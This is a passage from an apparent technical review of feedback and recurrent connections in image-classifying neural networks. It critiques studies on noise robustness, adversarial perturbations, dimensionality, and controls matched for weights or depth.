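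Among networks trained with dropout, the bottom-up stream had much lower dimensionality in those with feedback than in those without it. At the last time step, merging in the feedback lowered dimensionality further for clean, noisy and attacked images. In networks trained without dropout, merging lowered dimensionality only for noisy images. The merged activity also grouped the classes more like the top-down stream than the bottom-up one, so the feedback strongly influenced the first layer.

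These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't establish that lower dimensionality makes a network robust. Independent noise in thousands of pixels pushes the activity in many directions, which raises the estimated dimensionality. The estimates were roughly 12 to 26 for clean images and about 80 to 340 for very noisy ones. A network that filters out noise by any means will therefore tend to have a lower dimensionality as a result of its robustness.

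Noise, where dropout most affected how much feedback helped, is also an exception. After merging, the feedback networks trained with dropout were more accurate than those trained without it, despite having a higher dimensionality. Low dimensionality is not always desirable, since a network that responded identically to every image would have a dimensionality of zero and could not classify anything.

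It would be more informative to intervene on the networks directly. One experiment could restrict the first layer of a trained network without feedback to a few dimensions and test whether its accuracy under noise improves. Another could give a network with feedback the feedback from a different image. If the dimensionality stayed low but the accuracy collapsed, the content of the feedback would matter more than its compactness.

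### Small images, fresh noise and a borrowed attack

CIFAR-10 images are small, and 70% accuracy is low for this dataset. The Maxout network inside dasNet was above 90% in 2014. Greco and colleagues used no data augmentation, so that the networks would not see altered images in training. It remains open whether feedback would still help a better-trained network.

Another limitation is that the noise changed at each step. Both versions can average it out through their lateral connections, but feedback gives the network a second way to carry information from one step to the next. The network with feedback may therefore do better partly because it averages out the noise better. Repeating the test with the same noise at every step would show whether this is true. The FGSM images stayed the same throughout, so averaging can't explain the gain under attack.

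The attack was weak. Greco and colleagues computed the perturbations in one step on a separate two-layer network with a clean accuracy of 71.26%, then used them against all the other networks. Such perturbations often work best against networks similar to the one they came from, so the feedback network may have done better partly because its structure is less like the small network's. It has not undergone the white-box tests that other feedback networks have, so the result is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows the weights.

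### Silencing connections after training

Another way to separate the effects of lateral and top-down connections is to train a network with both and then switch one type off. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system*, with networks trained to classify photographs and to reproduce patterns of human brain activity. They had recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of 15 people looking at 92 pictures and calculated, moment by moment, how differently each brain region responded to the two pictures in every pair.

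The recurrent network had six convolutional layers and 4.0 million weights. Two controls without lateral or top-down connections had wider filters instead, which gave them 3.0 and 4.3 million weights. Each unit in the controls could also build up its own activity over time, so its response was not fixed. The recurrent network matched the brain data better in all three regions studied, and it classified 73.9% of test images correctly, compared with about 64% for the controls.

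Kietzmann and colleagues then silenced lateral or top-down connections at random, with increasing probability. This is dropout, applied after training to find out what the network depended on. Greco and colleagues cite the result as evidence that lateral connections contribute more than top-down ones. Kietzmann and colleagues concluded more tentatively that silencing either type had comparable effects on accuracy across the whole network, with "perhaps stronger reliance on lateral connectivity". Silencing the top-down input to the layer that modelled the earliest visual areas substantially impaired the network.

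Silencing a connection shows how much a trained network depends on it, but not how much better the network is than one trained without it. The other weights have adapted to the connection, so removing it can reduce accuracy even if a network trained without it would be just as accurate. The separately trained networks of Greco and colleagues are a better test of how much the connection helps. Kietzmann and colleagues also did not test noisy or adversarially perturbed images.

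### Deep Feedback Models with noise and scarce data

In *Deep Feedback Models*, published at the AISTATS conference in 2026, Calhas and Oliveira send feedback from the end of the network all the way back to its input. The network has a state $h$ with two parts: $u$, which determines the label, and $v$, which returns to the input as extra maps alongside the image $x$. With the settings they used for classification, the update simplifies to

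$$h(t+1) = h(t) + e^{-t}\, F\big([\,x,\ \text{softmax}(v(t))\,]\big)$$

where $F$ is an ordinary ResNet apart from the additional maps. The factor $e^{-t}$ shrinks the updates so that the state settles. Over five steps, the updates have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. The first, which the network computes before it has any useful feedback, has 64% of the total weight.

The noise test on ImageNet, in which the feedback network's lead shrank as the noise increased, used photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Calhas and Oliveira averaged the results over five training runs. They also trained a larger version on full-sized photographs, with a limited number of examples per class:

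| Training images per class | Feedforward | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 0.12% | 1.60% |
| 512 | 59.00% | 64.43% |
| All (about 1,280) | over 72% | over 72% |

With eight images per class, the feedback network was 13 times as accurate as the feedforward network. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so the feedforward network had learned almost nothing. The training recipe may be partly responsible. Calhas and Oliveira used a very high learning rate, partly to expose instability in the feedback, and designed the feedback network to cope with it. They don't report tuning the recipe separately for the feedforward network, which might do better with a lower learning rate, particularly with so few images.

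An earlier study of theirs, *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025), has a similar problem. A network had to mark the pixels of a polygon in a noisy artificial image. The average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.84 with feedback and 0.33 without. In an example at moderately high noise, the feedforward network labelled every pixel as part of the polygon. This looks more like a failure to learn the task than a limit on what a single pass can do.

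### Turning the feedback into a constant

*Deep Feedback Models* also includes a control with the same number of weights, steps and computations, but with the feedback always set to zero. Calhas and Oliveira trained this control and several other networks on clean medical images, then tested them on five datasets and on eight corruptions of one of them, a set of retinal photographs. The scores below are averages of the published results and measure how well a network ranks correct classes above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

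| Network | Five clean datasets | Eight corruptions | Gaussian noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| Feedback set to zero | 0.896 | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| Feedback active | 0.895 | 0.697 | 0.691 |
| Local recurrence (C-RBP) | 0.894 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

Active feedback made no difference on average with the clean images and helped slightly with the corrupted ones, mainly when they were darker or had less contrast. C-RBP, which has recurrence but no feedback to the input, did nearly as well on the corrupted images, though it has about 13 times as many weights.

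Calhas and Oliveira report that the feedback network significantly outperformed the control (p = 0.015). The same test on all 13 published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07. Even 0.07 overstates the evidence, because nine of the 13 averages come from one dataset and are not independent.

The control is also weaker than it appears, because it matches the amount of computation but its extra steps add no information. Each update depends only on the image and the feedback, so if the feedback is constant, every step repeats the same calculation. Five steps then give practically the same result as one, multiplied by 1.57. Calhas and Oliveira attribute the control's lead over ResNet-50 to iteration, but it must come from differences in training or from chance. On the clean images, this lead is larger than any effect of the feedback.

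Under Gaussian noise, the feedback network did slightly worse than the plain ResNet-50. It did better in the ImageNet experiment, where the training images were also noisy. Similarly, the feedback networks of Greco and colleagues handled noise only after training with some random disturbance. Predify's loops, however, improved accuracy under noise after training only on clean images. Its feedback layers had learned to reconstruct normal activity, so the need for noise in training may apply mainly to feedback trained for classification.

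### Deeper networks as the control

A loop might help by adding processing stages, and the most demanding control for this is a deeper feedforward network. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, included such controls among 15 networks. Some of the networks had lateral connections, some top-down and some both. For two families of networks, they built a deeper feedforward version with about as many weights as the largest recurrent one. The networks had to sort objects into eight categories when clutter, occluding blobs, missing parts or scrambled detail made the objects hard to recognise.

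Accuracy rose with network size, and the type of connection seemed to make no difference, even under the most difficult conditions. Recurrence brought the networks closer to human accuracy, but no more than extra layers did. Larger recurrent networks were also worse than smaller ones at reproducing the specific confusions people made between categories.

Maniquet and colleagues trained the final stage of each network 20 times. All 20 runs started from the same weights, which came from a single round of training on ImageNet, so the runs differ less than separately trained networks would. Variation between separately trained networks could hide a small benefit from feedback.

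Kang and colleagues trained every design in their occlusion study from five different starting points. A recurrent network limited to one time step did worse than all the other recurrent and feedforward networks, even though it had as many weights as the version that ran for more steps. A recurrent network's weights are evidently of little use without the extra steps, so matching only the number of weights can be unfair to either the recurrent or the feedforward network, depending on how many steps the recurrent one runs.

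Feedback may also have some effects that accuracy doesn't measure. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration* describes networks that identify an object from a picture and a sound, either of which may be ambiguous or misleading. In one version, modelled on the human brain, the auditory layers send feedback to the visual ones. This feedback can strengthen a unit's response and make the unit slightly easier to activate. The control has the same connections between layers, but they all act as ordinary forward inputs. Over ten training runs, the two were about equally accurate when trained on a single type of task. When the picture and the sound conflicted and neither was clear, the feedback network consistently favoured the picture, whereas the control's preference varied across tasks and training runs.
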